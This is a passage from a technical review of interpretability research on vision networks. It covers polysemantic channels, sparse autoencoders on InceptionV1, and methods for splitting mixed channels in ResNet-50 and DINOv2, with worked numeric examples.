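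The 80% accuracy doesn't tell us how many units are pure, because participants can easily choose a photograph of a car over one of a lake even if the nine reference images include both cats and cars. The fall in accuracy is more suggestive of mixed units, since we would expect it if second subjects appear among the weaker activations. Zimmermann and colleagues doubt this explanation because the activations form a single smooth hump rather than separate peaks, but two features with overlapping ranges of strength can also form a single hump. The fall might also occur simply because weaker examples of one subject are harder to recognize.

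Extending the study to all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would have cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a model that measures how similar two images look. It compares each new photograph with the two sets of reference images and estimates the probability of a correct choice. Averaged over 20 such tasks, this score correlated at 0.80 with the human results for single units, close to the limit of 0.82 set by noise in the human data. They also used the score to predict which untested units in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 would be easiest and hardest to interpret, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

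A mixed channel gets a somewhat lower score. Suppose two images have a similarity of 0.8 if they show the same subject and 0.2 otherwise. For a pure cat channel, a new cat photograph has an average similarity of 0.8 to the strong examples and 0.2 to the weak ones, a margin of 0.6. If four of the nine strong examples show cars, the margin falls to 0.33. The choice is still correct, so a moderately high score doesn't rule out a second subject.

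Across more than 70 million units in 835 networks, the score tended to be lower in networks that classify more accurately. It also varied with a layer's position and width. The earlier finding of little difference between networks came from a much smaller sample.

### Deeper layers and larger networks

Mu and Andreas's 31% applies to one layer of one network and can't easily be extended to others. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* scores how mixed each channel is and compares two successive stages of a network. The median score in the later stage was above the 75th percentile of the earlier one. The paper attributes this difference to superposition, but the scores don't test that explanation.

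Other studies have found different results. In Bau and colleagues' AlexNet, people agreed on a description for 59% of channels in the first layer and 76% in the last. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no substantial trend with depth in most of their nine networks. These results may be compatible, since deeper channels tend to respond to whole objects, which are easier to name and to recognize as unrelated. For example, people might not call a stripe channel mixed even if it responds to both zebras and shirts.

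The count also depends on how a mixed channel is defined. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) sorts a channel's example images into two clusters and measures how much their content differs. This gives each channel a score, so the share counted as mixed depends on the cut-off. Because there are always two clusters, the score doesn't distinguish a channel with two subjects from one with five.

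For larger networks, an average can hide two opposite trends. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) studied "Rosetta neurons", pairs of neurons in two separately trained networks that are each other's closest match when both networks process the same images. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by 60%. Rosetta neurons became more selective in larger networks, while the other neurons, which made up a growing share of the total, stayed less selective.

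This could explain why scale didn't help Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's participants, who saw randomly chosen units. Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern with a capacity budget like the one in the toy models. They assume the network has more features than neurons at every size, so their calculation can't show that superposition causes the pattern.

All of these studies examine single units, and people might find networks easier to understand along other directions. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested directions that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision transformers. Its 377 participants predicted where in a new image a feature would be active and described what it represented. The four general-purpose models were harder to interpret than ordinary classifiers of the same size, and interpretability did not correlate with performance on any task. Poorly chosen directions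 therefore can't be the only reason some networks are harder to interpret than others.

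## Missing curve detectors recovered from groups of channels

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have worked better in the early layers of InceptionV1 than in some vision transformers, where people struggled to interpret the directions that the SAEs found. Liv Gorton trained SAEs on InceptionV1's first five layers for *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. Earlier researchers had measured the curve channels of mixed3b in detail, so Gorton could test the SAE directions in the same way as those channels.

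### Ten channels with gaps between them

Mixed3b has ten curve channels, each with its own preferred orientation. *Curve Detectors* measured their activations on drawings of single curves with different orientations and radii. A channel responds to tight curves over a wider range of orientations than to flat ones, because a tight curve contains more orientations, with a full circle containing all of them. The measurements also showed that some barely visible changes to a drawing move the activation by several standard deviations.

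A radial tuning curve summarizes the results for the whole family. It plots each channel's activation as a distance from the centre, in the direction of the curve's orientation, so each channel forms a lobe. *Curve Detectors* claims the ten channels together cover all orientations, but its plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. This is partly because mixed3b also has "double curve" channels, which respond to curves at two very different orientations and help fill the gaps.

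A double curve channel alone doesn't show which of its two curves is present, but other channels may help distinguish them. In an invented example, a left curve activates the double channel at 1 and channel P at 0.5, and a right curve activates the double channel at 1 and channel Q at 0.5. Adding the double channel and P, then subtracting twice Q, gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for the left curve and 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 for the right one. This combination is a left-curve detector, although none of the three channels is one by itself. An SAE searches for such combinations without anyone specifying what they should detect.

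### How a sparse autoencoder chooses directions

An SAE approximates an activation vector $x$ as a constant vector plus a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + c_i).$$

The set of directions is the dictionary. The encoder weights $e_i$ and the threshold $c_i$ determine how active each dictionary feature is. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize a loss. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give its standard form, an average over activation vectors:

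$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\Big].$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, penalizes the total activation of the dictionary features, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Without the penalty, a dictionary with more directions than channels could reconstruct the same vector in infinitely many ways. Suppose a layer has two channels with values 3 and 4. With one dictionary feature per channel, the activations add up to 7. A single feature along the direction (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs the same vector with an activation of 5. More generally, if all directions have length one, the activations can't add up to less than the length of the vector they produce, and they equal that length only when a single direction produces the whole vector. The penalty is therefore lower for a dictionary that has one direction for each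 pattern that occurs often.

Halving an activation and doubling the length of its direction would lower the penalty but leave their product unchanged. A common remedy is to fix the lengths at one. Gorton instead multiplied each activation by the length of its direction, which removes the advantage of long directions.

The settings varied by layer:

| Layer | Dictionary features per channel | Penalty $\lambda$ |
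|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 2 | 0.0000001 |
| conv2d1 and conv2d2 | 4 | 0.000005 |
| mixed3a and mixed3b | 8 | 0.0000035 |

For mixed3b, the main SAE covered only the 5×5 branch, where the curve detectors are concentrated. That branch has 96 of the layer's 480 channels, so an eightfold expansion gives 768 dictionary features. The researcher chooses the dictionary size in advance, so a dictionary with more features than channels is not evidence that the network stores that many features.

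The SAE was trained on 5 billion activation vectors, taken from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Most positions, such as those on plain backgrounds, produce only small activations. To use less computation on them, Gorton sampled positions with probability proportional to the magnitude of their activations. If one position has a magnitude of 8 and two others have 1 each, the first gets 80% of the draws. This favours patterns that activate the layer strongly, which may make a channel's weaker second subject harder to find.

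### Curves that no single channel detects

Some of the dictionary features closely match the known curve channels. Others respond to curves at several of the orientations those channels miss. Gorton followed *Curve Detectors* in testing the features with similar drawings and reporting their responses in standard deviations. This evidence is more convincing than a set of the photographs that most strongly activate each feature would be, because the drawings vary one property at a time and show where a response begins, peaks and ends.

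It is less clear that each gap contained a separate missing feature. Orientation is a continuous property, and an SAE has to cover it with a finite number of directions. Suppose a layer represents orientation as a point on a circle of radius 1 in a plane, which takes only two dimensions. If the dictionary has directions every $s$ degrees, a curve midway between two of them needs a total activation of

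$$\frac{1}{\cos(s/2)}.$$

The penalty is 1.41 for directions 90 degrees apart, 1.08 for 45 degrees and 1.02 for 22.5 degrees, so each added direction lowers it by less and less. A larger dictionary might therefore contain more curve detectors even though the network is unchanged. This is a form of feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one feature of the network among several dictionary features. Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE can split features and still score well on the usual evaluations.

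Each real curve channel responds only to a limited range of orientations, so the channels don't form a flat circle, but the same reasoning applies to any smooth path through activation space. If we trained dictionaries of several sizes and the number of curve features kept growing with dictionary size, the features would probably be arbitrary points along a continuum. If the number leveled off, a fixed set of detectors would be more plausible. In either case, the layer carries information about curves at the missing orientations, which a list of its single-channel detectors would leave out.

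### Brightness, boundaries and fur

The Circuits researchers couldn't assign channel conv2d1:44 to any family when they catalogued the early layers. The SAE separates its response into several features, including brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast, and complex Gabor filters (edge detectors that tolerate changes in an edge's exact position and in which side is darker). One of the gradient detectors, conv2d1/f/196, looks relatively pure at all activation levels, even though channel 44 contributes more to it than any other channel does.

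The second example, channel mixed3b:376, is more a mixture of a general and a specific response than of unrelated subjects. It detects boundaries between objects and responds more strongly when one side is fur. Gorton found that the SAE seems to split it into a generic boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries at the same orientation.

The two resulting features seem simpler than the channel, but the penalty alone could produce such a split. Suppose a layer represents "boundary" as (1, 0) and "fur" as (0, 1), so that a fur boundary is (1, 1). Two dictionary features along these directions need a total activation of 2 for the fur boundary, while a single feature along (0.71, 0.71) needs only 1.41. If fur boundaries are common, the SAE can lower the penalty by giving them their own direction, and the generic boundary feature then stays inactive on them. Researchers call this feature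 absorption. The label "boundary" would then be misleading, because the feature would detect only boundaries without fur.

Gorton doesn't report whether the generic boundary detector also responds to fur boundaries, so absorption remains possible for channel 376. Comparing the detector's activations on boundaries of similar contrast with and without fur could test this. Absorption would matter a lot when explaining a classifier's decision, because a boundary score of zero might mean only that a more specific feature had activated instead.

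### Splitting a double curve

Channel mixed3b:359 is one of the double curve channels. Its three strongest dictionary features are one detector for each of the two curves and a third feature that responds to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with higher L1 penalties to test this. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the corresponding double curve feature fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-curve features grew.

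An invented example with three channels shows why one might expect this if the double feature is an artefact. Channel 359 responds to both curves, channel P only to the left one and channel Q only to the right one:

| Input | Activation vector (359, P, Q) | One way to reconstruct it | Total activation | Another way | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left curve | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | Double feature along channel 359, plus one along P | 1.4 | Left-curve feature | 1 |
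| Right curve | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | Double feature along channel 359, plus one along Q | 1.4 | Right-curve feature | 1 |
| Both at once | (1.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Left-curve and right-curve features | 2 | A feature for the combination | 1.81 |

With a low penalty, an SAE might learn a dictionary that uses the double feature to represent part of each single curve. Raising the penalty increases the loss from using the double feature this way, so single-curve features should replace it, which matches the pattern in Gorton's results.

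If the double feature instead represented both curves appearing together, a higher penalty should favour keeping it, because it needs less total activation than two separate features. The observed decline is evidence against this explanation, although a combination that is too rare might be dropped from the dictionary anyway.

The general weakening that an L1 penalty causes also doesn't fully explain the decline. For a pattern of true strength $s$ along one direction, the SAE minimizes $(s-f)^2+\lambda f$, which gives $f = s-\lambda/2$ as long as this is positive. A higher penalty alone would therefore lower the activation of every feature. Since the single-curve activations rose, the SAE must have shifted some of the reconstruction from one feature to the others.

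The test is evidence that channel 359 responds to two separate patterns and that the remaining double feature comes at least partly from how the SAE was trained. But it covers one channel and three SAEs, and a maximum activation describes only the most extreme example. The penalty also favours giving frequent patterns their own directions, whether or not later layers distinguish those patterns. Two features could also share a channel only because the axes are mixed, so the split doesn't establish that the branch has more features than channels.

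### Features that cross branches

Gorton trained the main SAE on a single branch partly to save computation. There was also reason to expect little loss, because all the channels that contribute to a feature should be in one branch if the network represents each feature with the smallest filter that can detect it. However, in SAEs trained on all the branches of mixed3b, many features seemed to be spread over several branches. Even the feature most concentrated on the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there, and some features had almost none. Curve detectors were unusually common among the features concentrated on that branch.

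Preliminary results from mixed4e looked similar. In mixed5b, only a small fraction of features were concentrated on the 5×5 branch, and most were more spread out. Gorton argues that the curve features are still valid, but that an SAE trained on one branch will miss features hidden by superposition across branches. For instance, two features might have the same pattern of weights on the 5×5 branch and different patterns on the 3×3 branch. An SAE that receives only the 5×5 activations can't separate them, however large its dictionary.

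Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, therefore trained SAEs on whole layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e. These SAEs keep the 32 most active dictionary features at each position and set the others to zero. This replaces the L1 penalty and so avoids the weakening described above. The drawback is that the limit is 32 at every position, whether it shows an empty sky or a dog in front of a car. The dictionaries have 16 features per channel, and the training data came from the ten positions in each photograph with the largest activation vectors.

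The 5×5 branches of these layers seem to have related specialities. In mixed4a, the example features are for complex geometric shapes. In mixed4b and mixed4c, many are for animals in particular poses or parts of the image, and in mixed4d and mixed4e they are closer to particular species. Colour features in mixed4d rely heavily on the 1×1 branch. Bozoukov also traces a circuit in which features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c. The circuit then continues to features in mixed4d for white fluffy dogs and dogs' legs. Its first step resembles the union of dog-head poses that Olah and colleagues found among single channels.

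How specialized the branches are depends on the measure. Bozoukov reports that the animal feature in mixed4c has about 40% of its norm (the length of its direction vector) on the 5×5 branch, and counts it as specialized. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* lists 64 of the layer's 512 channels in this branch. If the percentage is a share of squared weights, a direction spread evenly over all channels would have 12.5% on the branch, so 40% is a clear concentration. If it is a ratio of lengths, the same even spread would give $\sqrt{64/512}$ = 35%, and 40% is only slightly higher. Bozoukov's description fits a ratio of lengths at least as well as a share of squared weights.

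Bozoukov also describes a 2024 blog post in which Gorton applied SAEs to mixed5b, a layer close to the class scores. Gorton found interpretable features in channels that had been polysemantic and traced a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b. Together, these studies cover the layers that contain the car circuit and 4e:55, the channel for cats and cars. Bozoukov's paper doesn't examine either, so we still don't know whether an SAE would divide 4e:55 into cat faces, cat legs and car fronts.

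### Would other dictionaries show the same features?

Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and presents its results as examples. They seem to represent a general trend, but the paper makes no systematic case for this. It doesn't estimate what share of the 768 features people can interpret, or how many mixed channels the SAE fails to separate. The results are therefore good evidence that SAEs can separate some mixed channels, but only weakly indicate how often they succeed.

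The choice of dictionary adds to the uncertainty. Training starts from random weights, and Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which the learned features depended heavily on this starting point or on the settings. One is Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. If a curve feature appeared with only one random start, it would be hard to attribute it to the network. In Gorton's test of channel 359, all three SAEs had recognizable versions of the same curve features, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't show how stable the features in the gaps are.

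An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial data of 100 dimensions, about as many as the 5×5 branch of mixed3b has. They generated 3,200 random feature directions and combined about 20 of them in each sample. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

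When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. One of them matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, a top-k SAE like Bozoukov's, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types explained 71% of the variance. The top-k SAE then recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, and these were almost all among the most common.

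This is a more serious problem for some of InceptionV1's features than for others. Each curve channel fires at about 10% of positions, so curves are common enough that an SAE should find them. An SAE could much more easily miss a rare second subject of a mixed channel. The experiment was harder than Gorton's in one respect, because it used 32 dictionary features per dimension instead of eight. It also didn't include the plain L1 version that Gorton used.

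Korznikov and colleagues then asked whether the usual evaluations would detect such failures in real networks. They trained SAEs on language models and compared them with versions whose components they had frozen at random values. In one version, each dictionary direction could move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On the model they studied most closely, the fully trained SAE and the best frozen versions scored as follows:

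| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen at or near random values |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict activations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons across models and layers, and were significantly better at the last two tasks in about two thirds of them. But the differences were small, so a high score alone is little evidence that training found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues also point to work in which SAEs found apparent features in transformers with random weights, which had no learned features to find. They present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of the method itself.

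It is hard to say how much of this applies to the curve features. A direction that must stay near a random starting point has almost no chance of pointing towards a given feature. For 768 random directions in 96 dimensions, the chance that any has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the feature is less than one in ten billion. If Gorton's curve directions are real, a frozen dictionary would therefore be very unlikely to contain them.

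A frozen dictionary might still contain features that look like curve detectors. Each curve channel has a smooth peak of activation around its own orientation, and a random combination of ten such channels could happen to peak in a gap between those orientations, though it would probably respond to many other things as well. A useful control would be to give a frozen dictionary the same drawings and count how many of its features have a single clean peak. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test a convolutional network. For images, they only compared trained and random SAEs by eye on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Some trained features in two of its layers were clearer than the random ones, but many in two other layers were ambiguous.

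In a convolutional network too, a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each feature responds to only one thing. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE on the last stage of a ConvNeXt network that recognizes aircraft. The SAE has 8,192 features for 768 channels and explains 99.8% of the variance on held-out images. Yet one feature responds mostly to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines, and another responds to the fairings under the wings and various parts of the fuselage. The landing gear and engines could be seen as parts of a single aircraft type, since that feature's top examples are all Boeing 737s. Sharma counts such mixtures as a limitation of the method.

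Sharma also ran a kind of test that the curve features lack. For eight selected features, the experiment set the feature's activation to zero, converted the result back into channel values and let the classifier finish its computation. It compared the change in the class scores with the effect of removing a random feature, and with the effect of passing the activations through the SAE without removing anything. The last control matters because every imperfect reconstruction alters the activations a little. (The next case avoids this error altogether by splitting a channel exactly.)

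Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by the evidence they need, from claims that a feature is present in the activations to explanations of the network's computation. The drawings show that one can read the missing orientations from mixed3b. To show that InceptionV1 uses them, someone would have to remove the new curve features and measure whether later circle and spiral detectors respond less.

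### Are directions the right unit?

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue that a direction's meaning may change with its strength. All of the work described above assumes that it stays the same. Doubling a layer's activations in a purely linear network would double the class scores and leave the predicted class unchanged, but in a network with ReLUs it can switch later channels on or off. Suppose two later channels compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-3)$ from the strength $h$ of an earlier direction. At strength 2 their values are (2, 0), and at strength 4 they are (4, 1), so the direction in the later layer changes even though the earlier direction doesn't. When Black and colleagues scaled up a layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, InceptionV1 classified it as a cheetah.

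They propose describing a network by its polytopes instead. A polytope is a region of activation space in which the same set of later channels is on. The small example has one such region between strengths 0 and 3 and another above 3. Within each region, the later computation is a single linear function, so a direction can keep a consistent meaning. A polysemantic direction may then pass through several regions, each with one meaning. Cats and cars could activate 4e:55 equally but fall in different regions because they activate other channels differently.

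This description is mathematically exact for a ReLU network, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of channels. Black and colleagues concede that polytopes are much harder to reason about, and that directions capture a substantial part of what networks represent. Their example is fairly mild, since a cheetah is also a big cat. They used a version of InceptionV1 with batch normalization, which the original lacks. Gorton, by contrast, corrected small differences between the original and a later copy.

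SAEs already partly fit this view, because a dictionary feature has a threshold as well as a direction and so is active only on one side of a boundary in activation space. Gorton also sampled photographs from ten activation ranges for each feature, which should reveal any change of subject between weak and strong responses. These checks concern what activates a feature, but the objection also concerns the feature's effects on later layers. Testing those effects would require adding a curve feature at several strengths and checking whether the same later channels respond each time.

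## A channel for digital clocks and cauliflower, split in two

Channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 responds strongly to photographs of digital clocks and of cauliflowers. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) replaced it with one channel for each subject and a third that corrects for what the two have in common. The replacement is meant to leave the network's outputs unchanged, whereas a sparse autoencoder only approximates a layer's activations. The paper also defines "polysemantic" by where a channel's input comes from rather than by how the images that activate it look to a person, so a computer can check whether a channel is polysemantic.

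### Two classes, two sets of inputs

To find candidate channels, Hesse and colleagues compute each channel's attribution to a class's logit for every training photograph of that class, then divide it by the total for the layer. A channel is relevant to the class if its share exceeds 3% in more than 75% of the photographs. An equal share among the layer's 2,048 channels would be about 0.05%, so only channels with a large influence pass. A channel that is relevant to two or more classes becomes a candidate.

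Many candidates aren't polysemantic. A channel can be relevant to several breeds of dog because it responds to fur, which they all have. To tell such channels from real mixtures, Hesse and colleagues look one layer back. They expect a shared concept to reach the channel through the same upstream channels for both classes, and unrelated concepts to reach it through different ones. For class $t$, they average the attribution of each upstream channel $i$ to the candidate $c$:

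$$R_i(t) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x\in X_t}\ \sum_{\text{positions}} a_i(x)\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial a_i(x)}.$$

Here $X_t$ is the set of training photographs of the class, $a_i$ is the activation of the upstream channel, and $S_c$ is the sum of channel $c$ over all positions. The last convolution in ResNet-50 has a 1 by 1 window, so the gradient before the ReLU is the weight from $i$ to $c$. So $R_i(t)$ is this weight times the total activation of channel $i$, averaged over the photographs of the class.

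Each class gives a list of numbers, and the channel counts as polysemantic if the cosine of the angle between two classes' lists is below 0.5. Channel 1660 counts as polysemantic because the cosine for digital clocks and cauliflowers is 0.47.

The cosine of 0.47 is close to the cut-off, but a cosine near zero would be surprising even for two subjects with so little in common. Upstream activations are never negative after their ReLU, so each upstream channel's contribution has the sign of its weight for both classes, and no term in the cosine can be negative. If the sizes of the contributions for two classes were unrelated and followed an exponential distribution (many small values and a few large ones), the cosine would be about 0.5. The measured value is therefore compatible with two subjects that use the upstream layer independently.

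Hesse and colleagues chose the cut-off using WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. For each pair of classes that share a relevant channel, they compared the cosine with the distance between the class names in WordNet. Almost all pairs with a cosine below 0.5 had names with very different meanings, so the criterion rarely flags a pair such as two breeds of dog. This is weaker evidence that the flagged channels are mixtures, because things with unrelated names can look alike. Cradles, buses and fire escapes, for example, all have vertical rails. Hesse and colleagues picked the thresholds by hand and don't report how many channels in the layer meet them, so there is no figure to compare with Mu and Andreas's 31%.

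### Three channels in place of one

To split the channel, Hesse and colleagues insert a new layer just before the last one. It is a copy of the last layer, except that three channels take the place of channel $c$. All three start with the original weights, and the method then deletes some of them. It treats an upstream channel as belonging only to class 2 if

$$\rho\,R_i(t_2) > R_i(t_1),$$

where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1, and as belonging only to class 1 if the inequality holds with the classes swapped. The first new channel loses the inputs that belong only to class 2, and the second loses those that belong only to class 1. The third, called the residual channel, loses both kinds and keeps what is left. The original channel then receives the first two with a weight of 1 and the residual with a weight of −1.

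The subtraction corrects for double counting. A shared input with weight $w$ appears in all three channels, which gives $w + w - w = w$. An input that belongs to one class appears once, which gives $w + 0 - 0 = w$. A constant term copied to all three channels is also counted once, like a shared input.

In an invented example, the channel has four inputs and $\rho$ is 0.5. A contribution is the weight times the input's activation.

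| Input | Original weight | Contribution for a clock | Contribution for a cauliflower | Weight in clock channel | Weight in cauliflower channel | Weight in residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Florets | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leaves | −0.5 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The original channel has a value of 5 for both photographs. The cosine between the two lists of contributions is only 0.04, so the channel is polysemantic by the definition. After the split, the clock photograph gives 5 in the clock channel, 1 in the cauliflower channel and 1 in the residual. The cauliflower photograph gives −1, 7 and 1, respectively. Adding the two channels and subtracting the residual gives the original value of 5 for each photograph (5 + 1 − 1 and −1 + 7 − 1).

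The negative value comes from the leaves. They appear only with cauliflowers, but they lower the channel's activation, and the inequality assigns their weight to the clock channel because 0 is greater than −2. If the new layer had its own ReLU, it would turn the −1 into 0, and the total would be 0 + 7 − 1 = 6. The split is therefore exact only if the ReLU comes after the three values are combined. Hesse and colleagues don't mention the ReLU, but their results include negative values, which implies this order.

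ResNet-50 also adds an earlier layer's output to the convolution's output before the ReLU. Splitting the convolution's weights doesn't divide the added part of the channel's value, and the paper doesn't discuss this complication.

### What the new channels respond to

Hesse and colleagues used training photographs to split the channel, then tested the split on other photographs. For clocks, the first new channel closely followed the original activation of channel 1660, while the second was mostly inactive. For cauliflowers, it was the other way round. In feature visualizations, the original channel's image mixes cauliflower patterns with parts of digital clocks, while each new channel's image mostly shows one of the two. Some faint cauliflower patterns remain in the clock image, perhaps because the two new channels still share several inputs.

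They then split every channel in the layer that met their definition. For each one, they divided the activations of the new channels by the activation of the original:

| Photographs of | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual | First + second − residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% | 105% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% | 104% |

The last column is simple arithmetic, and an exact split would make it 100%. (In their discussion, Hesse and colleagues assign the −9% and −21% to the opposite channels, which would give totals of 93% and 116%.) The inequality could explain the excess. Suppose an input with a negative weight contributes −1 for both classes, and $\rho$ is 0.5. Since −0.5 is greater than −1, the inequality holds in both directions. The rule then deletes the weight from all three channels, which makes the total too high. The published code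 may treat negative values differently. Hesse and colleagues don't report the modified network's accuracy, which would show whether anything changed.

The values above 100% and below zero fit the example with the leaves. When inputs that inhibit the channel for one class end up in the other class's channel, one part exceeds 100% and the other becomes negative. The separation is still good, since each new channel responds far more to its own class than to the other.

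Because the residual is about 0%, Hesse and colleagues infer that it carries hardly any information and needs no explanation. However, the method automatically sets $\rho$ to the value that best separates the two new channels. If $\rho$ is 1, every input goes to the class with the larger average and nothing counts as shared, so the residual is empty whatever the two subjects have in common. The paper doesn't list the values of $\rho$ used.

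The test also covers only photographs of the two classes in which the original channel contributed more than 3% of the logit. If channel 1660 also responded to honeycombs, both new channels would keep any honeycomb inputs that the two classes use about equally. The residual would cancel the duplicate in the total, but the "clock" channel on its own would still respond to honeycombs. Hesse and colleagues suggest applying the method repeatedly to channels with more than two subjects, but they haven't tried this.

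### Sorting photographs by route

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of separating a channel's subjects by their upstream inputs, and did so without changing any weights. The method takes the 100 photographs that most strongly activate a channel and computes a list of upstream attributions for each. The k-means algorithm then sorts these lists into two groups and finds the centre of each group. A new photograph is assigned to the group whose centre is nearer to its own list.

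Dreyer and colleagues call the groups virtual neurons. They separated the channel for lipsticks and wild boars mentioned earlier, and another for mazes and hairy dogs. Their method needs no class labels, but it only assigns each activation to a group and doesn't add a new value to the network. Hesse and colleagues built actual channels because an optimizer needs such a value to maximize.

An earlier method, from *Disentangling Neuron Representations With Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023), groups photographs by the activations of the channel's own layer. These activations describe everything in the photograph, including things that don't affect the channel. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of channel 1028, which responds to vegetation on the horizon. An airplane or a boat in one photograph makes its activations less similar to another's, even though the channel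 responded to the same thing in both. Upstream attributions largely leave out such objects.

To compare the methods, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each photograph to the part that activated the channel and used CLIP to measure distances between the crops. A good sorting has small distances within groups and large distances between them. On ResNet-101, sorting by upstream attributions did better than sorting by activations, and nearly as well as sorting the crops directly with DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. The pattern was the same with three to five groups and on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

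In a second test, pairs of image crops that CLIP judged to be similar also tended to have similar upstream attributions, and this correlation was stronger than the one for activations. This is the best evidence that upstream attributions are related to what a person would see in the images. But the test used CLIP's judgments in place of a person's, and Dreyer and colleagues say that tests with people are still needed. K-means also returns two groups for any channel, including a pure one, so one has to check how far apart the groups are before concluding that there are two subjects.

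### Splitting without labels

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, combine the two approaches. Like PURE, their method finds groups without class labels, and like Hesse and colleagues' method, it builds the parts into the network. It works as follows:

1. It collects the positions at which a channel is most active. In the main experiment, these are 400,000 positions, about a sixth of those sampled.
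2. At each position, it multiplies the upstream activations by their weights to get the contributions, and scales the list to length one so that only the pattern counts.
3. It groups the lists with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters and decides how many there are.
4. It gives each upstream weight to the part, or parts, whose group uses it clearly more than the others. If there is no clear winner, it divides the weight equally among all the parts.

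The constant term is divided too, so the parts add up to the original value before the ReLU, and no residual channel is needed. The comparison in the last step also uses absolute values, which avoids the problem with negative weights. With the four inputs from the example and the same $\rho$, the clock part would have the weights (1, 0, 0.25, 0) and the cauliflower part (0, 1, 0.25, −0.5). The two parts give 4.5 and 0.5 for the clock photograph and 0.5 and 4.5 for the cauliflower photograph, which add up to 5 in both cases.

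The main results are for DINOv2, which is a vision transformer. The only convolutional network that Bağcı and colleagues tested is ConvNeXtV2-Base, whose results are in an appendix. The comparison below includes one of the strongest sparse autoencoders they tried, a type called Matching Pursuit:

| Network | Units | Similarity of top images | Predictability from one concept | Classification accuracy |
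|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (transformer) | Original | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| | DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |
| | Sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | Original | 9.9 | 18.2 | 86.7% |
| | DUNE | 32.7 | 18.5 | 86.7% |
| | Sparse autoencoder | 30.4 | 33.0 | 86.7% |

The similarity score compares the network's own representations of the 100 images that most activate a unit. The predictability score measures how well a single named concept predicts the unit's activation on new images, including those that activate it weakly.

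On DINOv2, splitting greatly improved both scores without reducing accuracy. As a control, Bağcı and colleagues divided each unit's weights into random groups. This gave scores of only 35.7 and 13.4, so the improvement doesn't come just from having more units. Splitting also produced parts that were 92% similar on average across repeated runs, compared with 87% for the most stable sparse autoencoder and 13% for a plain one.

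The convolutional results are much weaker. The images that most strongly activated each part were more alike than those for the original channel, but a single concept predicted a part's activation hardly better than it had predicted the channel's. All four sparse autoencoders did better on this measure. Three vision-language models judged whether each unit's top images showed a single concept, and their judgments placed DUNE fourth of six methods. DUNE's exactness was also less of an advantage, because none of the autoencoders lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In a convolutional classifier, DUNE guarantees that the parts sum exactly to the original channel, but there is little evidence so far that each part represents a single concept outside its strongest activations.

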